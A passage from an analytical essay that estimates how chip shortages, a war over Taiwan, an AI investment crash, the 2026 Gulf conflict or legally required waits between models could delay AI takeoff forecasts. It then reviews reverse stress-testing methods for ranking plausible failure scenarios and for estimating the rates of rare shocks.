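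One candidate is a wartime crash programme in which a government pools the compute of several labs. If compute normally triples every year, multiplying a lab's compute by $k$ brings later milestones forward by $\ln k/\ln 3$ years. The plan has six months to spare, which is used up once $k$ reaches $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. A lab with 10% of the world's AI compute would reach that multiple if the government gave it another 7.3% of the world's total, though it would need some time to turn the extra chips into better models. A six-month shift is too small to overturn the forecast at the two-year threshold. A milestone due within a year can't arrive two years early, so a search for two-year errors in a near-term forecast will find only delays.

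Other shocks could upset a plan while hardly changing the forecast date of takeoff. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China might use a blockade to extract concessions in a dispute short of war. The United States might then loosen its export controls, or give China access to the technology of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The leading American lab might carry on much as before, but a plan that relies on an American lead to allow time for caution would be at risk.

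A war could delay AI and still break the plan. A 70% cut in new chips for 18 months delays AI by about ten months, which stretches the plan's 24 months to 34. But according to the same essay, there will be "little room for safety research" if governments start treating AI as a matter of national security. If safety work stopped for the 18 months of the shortage, the plan would have 16 months of working time left, two fewer than it needs, despite the delay.

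### How long a chip shortage would have to last

The delay formula used earlier for the 70% cut is easy to run backwards. If nobody destroys any installed chips, a delay of $D$ years takes a shortage lasting

$T = \dfrac{D}{1 - g_s/g_0}$

where $g_0$ and $g_s$ are again the growth rates of compute in normal times and during the shortage. With compute normally tripling every year, this gives:

| Cut in new chips | Speed of progress during the cut | Duration for a two-year delay | Nearest milestone that could slip two years | Duration for a four-month delay |
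|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% of normal | 2.0 years | Any | 4 months |
| 90% | 17% | 2.4 years | 5 months away | 5 months |
| 70% | 43% | 3.5 years | 18 months away | 7 months |
| 50% | 63% | 5.4 years | 3.4 years away | 11 months |

The durations rise steeply because a partial cut delays progress by less than its percentage. Halving the supply of new chips turns a yearly tripling of compute into a yearly doubling, and on a logarithmic scale a doubling is 63% of a tripling. Each year of a 50% cut therefore delays progress by 0.37 years, while each year of a 90% cut delays it by 0.83. A complete halt delays progress by at most one year for each year it lasts. So a shortage that lasts less than two years can't cause a two-year delay unless something else also goes wrong, such as the destruction of existing chips. Destruction alone would have to eliminate 89% of existing chips to cause that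 delay, because compute normally grows ninefold in two years.

The fourth column matters for anyone who expects AI to arrive soon, because a shortage delays nearby milestones less. With a 70% cut, a lab takes 3.5 years to make 18 months of normal progress, so a milestone that would otherwise be less than 18 months away can't slip by two years, however long the shortage lasts. For a SAR due in September 2027, a shortage starting in January would have to remove at least 84% of new chips to cause a two-year slip. A 70% cut lasting seven months would be enough for a four-month slip.

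### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (those that do calculations rather than store data), according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). The share is probably higher for AI, since Lawfare puts it at virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading models. Finished machines also depend on Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's next AI platform relies on 150 suppliers there. If Taiwan were cut off, a factory in Arizona might therefore keep producing chips that nobody could turn into working servers.

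In Bloomberg Economics' model, a blockade cuts the output of advanced electronics by 60%, and a war between the United States and China cuts it by 75% outside China. The economists think the fighting would plausibly last a few months but model it as a year, partly for simplicity. Losing 62% of new AI chips for a year would delay AI by six months, and losing 75% would delay it by eight. Either delay would push a SAR from September 2027 into 2028, but neither is close to two years.

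Damage to the factories matters more than the length of the fighting. Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully, because many military targets are near industrial sites. Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to decades. The shortest is the time other chipmakers would need to catch up with TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection* reports an expert's warning that a single well-placed missile could prevent anyone from buying a new iPhone for three years. One analysis quoted in the essay on Taiwan war timelines projects that world microprocessor output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that building alternative sources of supply will take decades.

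These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A rival can match TSMC's technology long before it matches TSMC's volume, and a country can get plenty of chips from abroad long before it makes enough of its own. Whether the delay reaches the two-year threshold depends on how long AI companies would go without most of their new chips. If they lost all of them for 20 months, the delay would be 20 months, and four months of fighting before rebuilding could start would bring it to two years. Losing 90% for three years would cause a delay of two and a half years. But if factories elsewhere kept supplying 38% of planned deliveries, the shortage would have to last 4.1 years to reach the threshold (or 2.7 years if those factories could not expand).

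New factories outside Taiwan would therefore make the forecast much harder to overturn. If half of all AI chips came from elsewhere, and companies could package them without Taiwan, losing Taiwan completely would cut supply by 50%, and the cut would have to last more than five years to overturn the forecast. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, shortages of labour and water make this doubtful, and the new plants may come too late to make a meaningful difference to the AI race.

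Stockpiles are a weaker protection. Chatham House says that companies can't easily stockpile chips or swap one kind for another. Growth makes the problem worse for AI. When a lab's purchases triple every year, a stockpile equal to last year's purchases would last less than six months.

### A collapse in AI investment

Chip deliveries can also fall because buyers no longer want to pay for them. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case a real breakthrough attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and a fall in investment then caused a recession. BIS warns that disappointing returns on AI could lead to a "protracted investment bust".

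The Bank of England has modelled what such a disappointment would do to Britain. In its scenario, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow compared with governments, and British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank doesn't say how far spending on AI chips would fall, which is the number a takeoff forecaster needs.

Higher borrowing costs alone wouldn't stop the spending. Barclays expects the five largest American buyers of AI data centres to meet $240 billion of their 2026 investment needs with investment-grade bonds. An extra 3.5 percentage points of interest on that would cost them $8.4 billion a year, while BIS expects them to invest more than a trillion dollars over 2025 and 2026. A refusal to lend at all is the greater danger, since the companies' investment is now outpacing the cash they generate.

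Past booms give a rough idea of how far investment could fall. An investment strategist writing in The Jakarta Post (2026) cites official American data showing that technology investment fell by 18.6% over the two years after the dotcom boom, and by 5% after each of two booms in the 1960s. After Britain's railway mania, investment fell by half, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient. Eliminating the excess would cut investment by a third, which is between the dotcom and railway falls.

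The historical fall of 18.6% isn't directly comparable with the 70% and 90% cuts in the earlier table. The table measures cuts against a plan in which deliveries keep growing, whereas the historical figures compare investment with its level before the crash. If AI companies' purchases fell by 18.6% over two years in which they would normally have grown ninefold, they would end up at about an eleventh of the planned level, a cut of about 91%. At a tripling per year, elevenfold growth takes 2.2 years.

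Whether the full 2.2 years turns into delay depends on what buyers do afterwards. If they immediately order enough for compute to triple again from its new level, they lose only about a year. If purchases start growing again from where the crash left them, the delay builds up towards the higher figure. Chips also get cheaper, so companies that cut their spending can still buy more compute with each dollar. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a dollar buys a third more compute every year:

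| Fall in spending over two years | Compute triples again at once | Purchases grow from the lower level | The same, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% (dotcom) | 1.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| One third (excess investment removed) | 1.1 years | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| One half (railways) | 1.1 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |

A dotcom-sized investment crash would therefore cause a delay close to the two-year threshold, and whether it reached two years would depend on the recovery. A railway-sized crash would cross the threshold unless buyers returned quickly. These delays build up over time. If a dotcom-sized crash began in January 2027, a milestone due that September would slip only to January 2028. Even without cheaper chips, a milestone would have to be due at least 2.2 years after the crash began to slip by two years.

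The historical figures could be too low, because American technology investment includes much ordinary software and equipment, and spending on AI chips could fall much further than the average. But a crash leaves existing chips intact and probably makes them cheaper. *The AI investment race* predicts fire sales of specialised hardware in a bust. A lab that still had money could buy its rivals' data centres, and its own compute might keep growing while the industry's stagnated.

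Contracts would also slow the fall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports an ECB estimate that large technology companies have more than $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. Some contracts in a similar Federal Reserve count require companies to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Share prices could still crash quickly. A BIS official interviewed by Wu (2026), in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, thinks a correction could move much faster than past banking crises. But chips that companies have already paid for would probably keep arriving for months.

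### The Gulf conflict of 2026

The war with Iran tested whether an energy and materials shock could delay AI. The Strait of Hormuz closed in early March, and the world lost 13% of its normal crude oil supply, compared with about 8% in the crises of the 1970s. BIS reports that the Middle East also supplies around a third of the world's seaborne helium, which chip factories need for cleaning and cooling. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that a shortage of key chemicals and materials could become a bottleneck in building AI infrastructure.

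There is little sign that it did. Some of Asia's largest technology companies said they had enough stock to avoid immediate production problems, though they grew more worried as the conflict continued. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, and energy prices fell back to just above their earlier level. Between December 2025 and July 2026, a period that includes the worst of the crisis, analysts raised their forecast of 2028 investment by the largest technology companies from under $600 billion to more than $1 trillion.

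A longer closure might have emptied the warehouses, but even a very pessimistic scenario gives a delay well short of the two-year threshold. Attacks cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas by 17%, and full repairs could take up to five years. Gas supply and chip deliveries have no fixed relation, but if chip deliveries also stayed 17% below plan for all five years, the delay would be under seven months.

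### A compulsory wait between models

A legal pause could stop progress without a chip shortage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined legislation that would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If all progress stopped during the wait, each wait would delay progress by two or three months. Two 60-day waits would be enough to cross the four-month threshold, but reaching two years would take nine 90-day waits.

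The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model and the lab could keep installing chips. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a law like this might break that condition rather than prove the forecast wrong. A safety plan would still gain the extra months. The law would also give the plan that needs 18 months some protection against a crash programme, unless the government running the programme exempted itself.

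### Shocks that come together

In March the Bank of England's committee warned that the conflict had made overlapping shocks more likely. The combined effect of such shocks on AI can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If a war cuts the supply of new chips by 75% while a market crash makes companies want only half as many as planned, factories can't meet even the reduced demand, so the crash adds no further delay until the war ends.

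A war over Taiwan would delay takeoff a great deal if the disruption outlasted the fighting. A year with 75% fewer chips would cause a delay of eight months, and a dotcom-sized fall in investment afterwards would add another 12 to 26, for a total of 20 to 34 months. Two shocks that might each be too small to overturn the forecast could therefore overturn it together. This sequence is quite believable. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would cost 9.6% of world GDP in the first year, and thinks that with Taiwan's factories offline, a market crash and an investment slump could add to the damage.

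Another Gulf crisis could probably also do the most harm through finance. Expensive energy raises inflation, and central banks respond by raising interest rates. The BIS warns that this could make asset prices fall sharply just when AI companies depend on borrowing. A helium shortage would have to last for years to delay AI by two years, but a short energy shock could set off an investment crash that lasts much longer than the shock itself.

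### If AI is doing the research

All these delays, apart from those caused by a legal wait, assume that progress follows compute. AI labour may already be driving part of it. The earlier bound, which credits compute with only 51% of current growth, cuts each delay caused by a shortage of chips roughly in half:

| Shock | Delay if progress follows compute | Delay if about half of progress needs no new chips |
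|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries 17% below plan for five years | 7 months | 3 months |
| Blockade of Taiwan, 62% fewer chips for one year | 6 months | 3 months |
| War over Taiwan, 75% fewer chips for one year | 8 months | 4 months |
| No new AI chips for 20 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 90% fewer chips for three years | 30 months | 15 months |
| Dotcom-sized fall in investment | 12–26 months | 6–13 months |
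| Railway-sized fall in investment | 13–32 months | 7–16 months |
| One-year war, then a dotcom-sized fall | 20–34 months | 10–17 months |
| Five legal waits of 90 days | Up to 15 months | Up to 15 months |

If progress follows compute, the long loss of Taiwan's factories overturns the forecast, and an investment crash may too, whether or not a war comes first. No shock in the right-hand column delays a milestone by as much as two years. For a delay that long there, a complete halt in new chips would have to last 3.9 years, and the milestone would have to be at least 1.9 years away.

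The forecast is even harder to overturn once AI has taken over the research. In the earlier calculation with the AI Futures Model's equation for software, a permanent halt in new chips at that point added 18 months to the takeoff with median parameters and seven months in the software-driven case. To add two years, an attacker would also have to destroy about 17% of the lab's installed chips in the median case and 53% in the software-driven case, assuming copies of the lab's best models survived.

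But a forecast can also be about the takeoff duration. With median parameters, the permanent halt more than doubles this duration, even though it moves the finishing date by less than two years. A conclusion that governments would have only a year to react would therefore be wrong.

Unlike the other shocks in the table, the legal wait restricts the use of new AI models rather than the supply of chips. Five waits of 90 days could extend a software-driven takeoff from eight months to as many as 23, which is longer than it would take if no new chips ever arrived. A forecaster who expects such a takeoff therefore has more reason to watch legislators, and less reason to worry about Taiwan's chip supply once the takeoff has begun.

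## The case for ranking failing scenarios by plausibility

If AI progress follows compute, a long loss of Taiwan's chip factories would delay it by more than two years, and an investment crash might do the same. A planner who can prepare for only one of these needs to know which is more likely. The search that found them can't settle this, because it measures only how much damage each shock does. The planner could go back to estimating a rate for every shock, but it is less demanding to search for failures first and then use a probability model only to rank them. Some errors that would make a probability badly wrong leave the ranking unchanged.

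### Finding the most plausible failure

Let $x$ be a list of shocks, $f(x)$ the likelihood of that exact combination, and $\ell$ the failure threshold. The most plausible failing scenario is the solution to

$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}(x) \geq \ell$

The term "design point" comes from engineering, where it means the most likely combination of stresses that would make a structure fail. Strictly, $f$ is a probability density, so each exact combination has a probability of zero, but we can still use $f$ to find that one combination is, say, ten times as likely as another.

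For example, suppose a company will run out of money if AI arrives six months late. Let $x_1$ be the shortfall in chip supply and $x_2$ the shortfall in investment, each in units of one standard deviation. The delay in months is $2x_1 + x_2$. Both shocks follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.5, since trouble in one market tends to come with trouble in the other. The likelihood is then proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where

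$d^2 = \dfrac{x_1^2 - x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.75}$

The quantity $d$, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a scenario is from normal conditions, allowing for the correlation. The most plausible failing scenario is the one with the smallest $d$. It causes a delay of exactly six months, because any scenario with a longer delay could be scaled down to a more likely one that still fails. Substituting $x_2 = 6 - 2x_1$ turns the numerator into $7x_1^2 - 30x_1 + 36$, which is smallest at $x_1 = 30/14$, so the scenario is about (2.14, 1.71).

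Here it is alongside three other scenarios that also cause a delay of six months:

| Scenario $(x_1, x_2)$ | $d^2$ | Likelihood relative to the top scenario | The same, with both standard deviations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.14, 1.71) | 5.1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 5.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| (3, 0), chips alone | 12 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| (1, 4), mostly investment | 17.3 | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The company should mainly worry about a moderate chip shortage combined with a moderate fall in investment. That combination is about thirty times as likely as a shortage severe enough to cause the delay by itself.

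### What the ranking depends on

The delay has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65 months, so the chance that it reaches six months is 1.2%. Changing the assumptions affects this chance and the top scenario differently:

| Standard deviations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Correlation | Most plausible failing scenario | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | (2.14, 1.71) | 1.2% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | (2.14, 1.71) | 13% |
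| 1 and 1 | 0 | (2.4, 1.2) | 0.4% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | (2.57, 0.86) | 9.5% |

Doubling both standard deviations makes failure eleven times as likely but leaves the top scenario where it was. The reason is visible in the general solution given by Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*. If $c$ lists the damage done by one unit of each shock and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and correlations, then for shocks centred on zero

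$x^* = \dfrac{\ell\,\Sigma c}{c^{\top}\Sigma c}$

Multiplying $\Sigma$ by any number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the number cancels. A forecaster who has underestimated all shocks by the same factor will get the probability of failure badly wrong but still prepare for the right scenario.

Ranking scenarios therefore requires their relative plausibility, not their absolute frequency. But the last two rows of the table show that the ranking also depends on the relative sizes of the shocks and the correlation between them. The gaps between scenarios are also less reliable than their order. The planner could almost ignore a chip shortage on its own under the original standard deviations, but doubling them makes it 42% as likely as the top scenario, so it probably deserves some preparation too.

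### Hand-picked scenarios and their blind spots

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, worked on the reverse of this problem. They set a limit on $d$ and searched for the largest loss within it. When losses are proportional to the shocks, the two searches give matching results. For the company above, a limit of 2.27 gives a worst delay of six months, in the same scenario. The choice between them depends on whether a failure threshold or a limit on plausibility is easier to defend.

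Their main example is a €1 million portfolio of loans in Swiss francs to borrowers who earn euros. A 3% fall in GDP, the kind of deep recession a stress tester might naturally pick, was 5.42 standard deviations from normal, yet it reduced the bank's expected profit on its riskier borrowers only from €16,001 to €15,950. In another scenario, exactly as far from normal, the franc rose, so borrowers owed more in euros and many defaulted. The expected loss was €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required.

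For safer borrowers, the direction of the worst move depended on how large a shock the search allowed. Within four standard deviations, the worst scenario was a weak franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. Within six, it was a strong franc, which caused a loss of €135,203. A tester who tried only moderate shocks would have prepared for a weak franc and missed the loss from a strong one.

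Breuer and colleagues also found that when a tester fixes only some of the shocks, the most plausible choice is to set the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, use the same principle to build a whole market scenario around a single imposed shock. In the company's case, a chip shock of 3 should come with an investment shock of 1.5, a pair about 4.5 times as likely as a chip shock of 3 with investment exactly normal. This doesn't break the rule that adding conditions can't make a scenario more likely, because "exactly normal" is a condition too. The 70% cut in chip deliveries tested earlier left everything else normal, so a version with some financial trouble would probably have been more plausible as well as more damaging.

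### Putting a number on plausibility

A board will want to know how plausible the top scenario is, but this is awkward to measure. Hurlin and colleagues score a scenario by the probability of any shock at least as far from normal as the scenario's. The company's top scenario scores 7.6%, although the company's chance of failure is only 1.2%. The score is higher because it includes distant shocks in every direction, even favorable ones.

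The score also depends on how many variables the model contains. Suppose the forecaster adds eight variables that have no effect on AI, such as rainfall in eight cities. The top scenario and the chance of failure stay the same, but the score rises to 88%. Hurlin and colleagues recommend using the score to compare different models, but that seems unsafe unless the models have the same number of variables. Breuer and colleagues had warned of this problem. In one of their examples, two managers test the same bonds at the same 95% level, one with 150 variables and the other with 310, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. They solved the problem by limiting $d$ itself instead of a probability calculated from it.

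In *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, McNeil and Smith (2012) offer a measure that is easier to interpret, half-space depth. A scenario's depth is the smallest probability on one side of any straight line through it. The company's top scenario has a depth of 1.2%, which matches the chance of failure, and adding rainfall doesn't change it. Among scenarios that are deep enough, McNeil and Smith pick the one that leaves an insurer with the fewest net assets, which they call the "least solvent likely event".

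### Learning the order from data

So far the forecaster has had to assume a normal distribution. Glasserman and colleagues instead estimate the scenario from past data. They average the shocks from only those periods in which losses reached the threshold, then reduce the average slightly if the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

They tried this on a basket of currencies, half in British pounds and the rest split equally among Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. In the most likely scenario for a large loss, the yen rises by 1%, which on its own would be a gain. The pound's worst months tended to be good months for the yen. Someone inventing a bad month for this basket would probably not have included a gain.

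The method's weakness is that it relies on very little data. The basket's record covers about 143 months, and the method used the worst 5%, or about seven months. When Glasserman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five variables and ten bad periods, a region that should have contained the true scenario 95% of the time contained it only 25–31% of the time. With 50 bad periods, the figure was 84–89%. An AI forecaster has no past two-year delays to average.

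In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) tries to get around this by learning from milder shocks. Large deviations is the branch of probability that studies how very rare events happen. Under fairly general conditions, the more extreme a failure is, the more tightly the failing cases cluster around the most likely combinations of shocks that cause it. Deo stretches every observed shock so that failures become more frequent without changing those combinations. If the stretch turns a one-in-a-million failure into a one-in-a-thousand failure, 1,000 observations would yield about one failing scenario.

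In a simulated reinsurance market, Deo's method closely reproduced the largest 0.1% of losses using at most 1,000 observations. A standard alternative, which matched each shock's own distribution but linked the shocks as a normal distribution would, produced no losses that large in 100,000 draws. Deo's method uses the same separation between order and frequency as the company example. It also assumes that extreme shocks combine in the same way as moderate ones, which is hard to check.

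### Reporting more than one scenario

Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on one scenario, even the most likely, can be misleading. Hurlin and colleagues, responding to the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise, therefore define a set of near-optimal scenarios, which includes every failing scenario whose likelihood is at least some fraction of the top scenario's. If the fraction is one half, the company's scenarios with a delay of exactly six months run from (1.76, 2.48) to (2.53, 0.94). If both standard deviations double, they run from (1.37, 3.26) to (2.91, 0.17). So a planner who doubts the standard deviations can keep the same top scenario but should prepare for a wider range around it.

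Hurlin and colleagues reduce such a set to perhaps five to twelve scenarios by starting with the most plausible and repeatedly adding whichever scenario differs most from those already chosen. They also suggest that the bank fix several levels of geopolitical tension and find the most plausible economic conditions that would cause a failure at each. If a failure at mild tension would require an implausible recession, the bank can concentrate on higher levels. They have not yet tried the method on a real bank's loans.

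### When heavy tails change the order

Heavy tails can make a probability estimate very wrong. Suppose the company's shocks jointly follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common choice for market data, with the same standard deviations and correlation as before. The chance of a six-month delay rises only from 1.2% to 1.6%, but the chance of a twelve-month delay rises from about one in 350,000 to about one in 1,000. Hurlin and colleagues show that the top-ranked scenario still stays the same, because likelihood still falls steadily as $d$ increases.

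This protection depends on the shocks sharing their heavy tails. In a joint t distribution, a single burst of volatility enlarges every shock at once, but shocks can also have separate bursts. With uncorrelated normal shocks, the top scenario was (2.4, 1.2). If each shock instead follows its own t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the standard deviations stay at 1, the top scenario moves to (2.92, 0.16), which is almost entirely a chip shortage. The old top scenario is then only about a third as likely as the new one. The standard deviations and correlations are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knew only those could not tell whether to prepare for a joint crisis or for one very large shock.

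### Several separate ways to fail

Some systems can fail under opposite shocks. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, studied a bank's portfolio of five currencies. Its large losses usually came when the Canadian and Australian dollars moved one way, but during the slowdown of 2015–16 and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they came when both currencies moved the other way. A search for the single most likely scenario would find only one of these patterns, so Zhou and Nolde split the data into two groups and found a scenario for each.

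A safety plan has the same problem. Suppose it fails if AI progress runs 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the forecast, which leaves too little time, or 2.7 behind, which exhausts the funding. With a normal distribution, early arrival is the more plausible failure, but late arrival still accounts for 36% of failures. The remedy is to start the search from many places and report the most plausible failing scenario in each region. Budnik's *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios* similarly explores a wide range of scenarios consistent with past economic shocks to find the weakest points of euro-area banks.

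Even then, ranking regions by their peaks may put the risks in the wrong order, because a region with a slightly lower peak can contain far more probability if it is much wider. A planner choosing between regions should therefore compare their total probabilities.

### Wars and other discrete events

A war either starts or doesn't, so it can't be varied by degree the way a fall in chip supply can. Hurlin and colleagues deal with this by measuring geopolitical risk on a continuous scale, and they suggest using an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, threats and terrorism. The planner can then estimate from past data how the economy moves with the index. But an invasion of Taiwan differs in kind from ordinary tension, and months of hostile headlines provide little evidence about what would happen if the chip factories stopped. Hurlin and colleagues accept that a better model would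 allow for such abrupt changes.

The alternative is to compare the rates of the events directly, but ranking then loses much of its advantage. Suppose a forecaster believes that a severe investment crash is three times as likely as a long loss of Taiwan's factories, but either estimate could be off by a factor of four. If both are off by the same factor in the same direction, the errors cancel. If they are off in opposite directions, the crash could be 48 times as likely as the loss of the factories, or the loss could be about five times as likely as the crash. In the company example, the same unknown factor applied to every shock, but an error about wars may not apply to financial crises.

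Ranking works better among scenarios that begin with the same event. To compare a war that destroys Taiwan's factories with one that only isolates them, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that the factories survive a war, but not how likely war is, since that is common to both scenarios. A military engineer might have a reasonable opinion about the factories' chance of survival without knowing anything about China's intentions.

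### The worst case over many models

A planner who doesn't trust any single probability model can start with a reference model, consider every distribution within a set distance of it, and take the worst result. Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár developed this approach for stress tests. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use it to choose policies that still perform tolerably when the policymaker's model is wrong.

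The usual distance is relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the alternative model, of the logarithm of how much likelier that model makes them than the reference does. If the reference model gives failure a probability $p$, the highest probability $q$ that any model within distance $\eta$ can give it satisfies

$q \ln\dfrac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\dfrac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta$

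For the company, with $p$ at 1.2%:

| Distance allowed | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% |
| 1.61 | 52% |

The last row gives the distance to the model with doubled standard deviations. That model puts the chance of failure at 13%, but a family wide enough to include it also includes much stranger models, which raise the worst-case chance to 52%. This worst case guards against errors nobody has thought of, but it can be far more pessimistic than any error the planner has in mind would justify.

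The choice of distance largely determines the answer. Hansen and Sargent advise including the models that would be hard to tell apart from the reference with the data available. At a distance of 0.05, twenty independent annual observations would typically favour a correct alternative by a factor of only about 2.7, so a planner could hardly rule it out. With a hundred years of data, the factor would be about 150. A short record therefore justifies a large distance, but it doesn't settle exactly how large, because people can disagree about how much evidence is enough. If the worst case determines how much money a company must hold, the company will presumably argue for a small distance, so a regulator has reason to set one distance for everybody.

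Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023), in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, start from a reference model in which shocks of random size arrive at a constant rate. They set a level that some measure of the losses must reach and look for the closest model that reaches it. The distance is therefore a result, not chosen in advance, and it shows how wrong the reference model would have to be for the losses to reach that level. For the company, the closest model with an average delay of six months is the original normal distribution with its centre moved to (2.14, 1.71), the most plausible failing scenario. Its distance from the original is 2.57, half of that scenario's $d^2$.

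However large the allowed distance, this kind of family can't include a model that gives a positive probability to an event the reference model treats as impossible, because the relative entropy is then infinite. The AI Futures Model has no term for war, so every model within a finite distance of it also gives war a probability of zero. The method can't help with wars until somebody adds a rate for them to the reference model, even a guessed one.

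## Can the frequency of large shocks be estimated?

Any rate of war that a forecaster adds to a takeoff model will be partly a guess. People who want to give each shock a probability think a careful guess is good enough to use, while those who prefer fixed scenarios doubt it. This is the first point on which the two sides really disagree, and each is right about some shocks.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

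The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting many similar cases. A fire insurer can't tell whether a particular house will burn down, but knows fairly well how many out of 10,000 will. He used "uncertainty" for events too unlike one another to count this way. Knight accepted that people facing uncertainty still form estimates and act on them, but thought nobody could insure them against being wrong.

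Anyone willing to bet on an event has a probability for it. Someone who would pay at most $5 for a ticket worth $100 if China invades Taiwan next year is treating the chance as about 5%. But another person with the same information might pay at most $1 or $15, and no set of similar cases would show which of them is right.

The later idea of deep uncertainty includes such disagreements. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined it in 2003 as a state in which the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how to model outcomes, what probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the results. Deep uncertainty is a matter of degree, and forecasters have a much smaller problem when their estimates differ by a factor of two than by a factor of a hundred.

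### What one event in 75 years can show

If a certain kind of shock has happened once in 75 years, the obvious estimate of its annual rate $\lambda$ is 1/75, or 1.3%, but the true rate could be far from this. A 95% interval excludes rates so low that the chance of at least one shock in 75 years would be under 2.5%, and rates so high that the chance of one or none would be under 2.5%. The chance of at least one is $1-e^{-75\lambda}$, which drops to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 0.03% a year. The chance of one or none is $e^{-75\lambda}(1+75\lambda)$, which drops to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 7.4%. The interval therefore runs from about 0.03% to 7.4% a year, and the chance of a shock in the next five years could be anything from 0.2% to 31%.

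The same method gives intervals for other records:

| Record | Rate per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None in 77 years | 0–4.8% | 0–21% |
| One in 75 years | 0.03–7.4% | 0.2–31% |
| Three in 100 years | 0.6–8.8% | 3–35% |
| Ten in 750 years | 0.6–2.5% | 3–12% |

The first row fits a full-scale invasion of Taiwan, which China has not attempted since 1949. The last row is the result of combining ten countries, each with one event in 75 years. The extra cases shrink the range from more than 200-fold to about fourfold, but the narrower range is valid only if all ten countries have the same underlying rate. If nine are peaceful and the tenth has a true rate of 5%, the combined interval is narrow but wrong for the one country the forecaster cares about. Older cases raise the same problem, since the great powers that often fought each other before 1945 had no nuclear weapons.

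Extra cases also narrow the interval less if they share a cause. Barro's 60 economic disasters in 35 countries would give an interval of 1.3–2.2% per country per year if they were independent. But most of them belonged to three worldwide shocks, and counting only those three shocks gives the much wider interval in the third row.

### Inferring the rate from prices

Economists might also be able to estimate how likely disasters are from share prices, because investors who fear a disaster will pay less for shares. *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2019) measures how much a model relies on this kind of inference. The term “dark matter” comes from astronomy, where nobody can see it directly but theories need it to explain how stars and galaxies move.

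They estimate a model's parameters twice, first from economic data alone and then with the added requirement that the model match asset prices. They look for the combination of parameters whose estimate improves most, and calculate

$\text{dark matter} = \dfrac{\text{variance from economic data alone}}{\text{variance with prices added}} - 1$

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the result is roughly how many times more economic data an estimate without prices would need to be as precise.

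Their simplest example is a share whose dividends grow at an unknown average rate. With a discount rate of 3%, the share should cost about 33 times its dividend if dividends don't grow and about 50 times if they grow by 1% a year. Because the price is so sensitive to growth, it seems to determine the growth rate very precisely, and the measure is about 84. But this precision depends on the pricing formula being right, and errors in the formula are hard to detect. Even if the formula's average price were wrong by six standard errors, the best available test would detect the error less than one time in ten, because a slightly different growth rate, which the dividend data can't rule out, would make the formula appear to fit.

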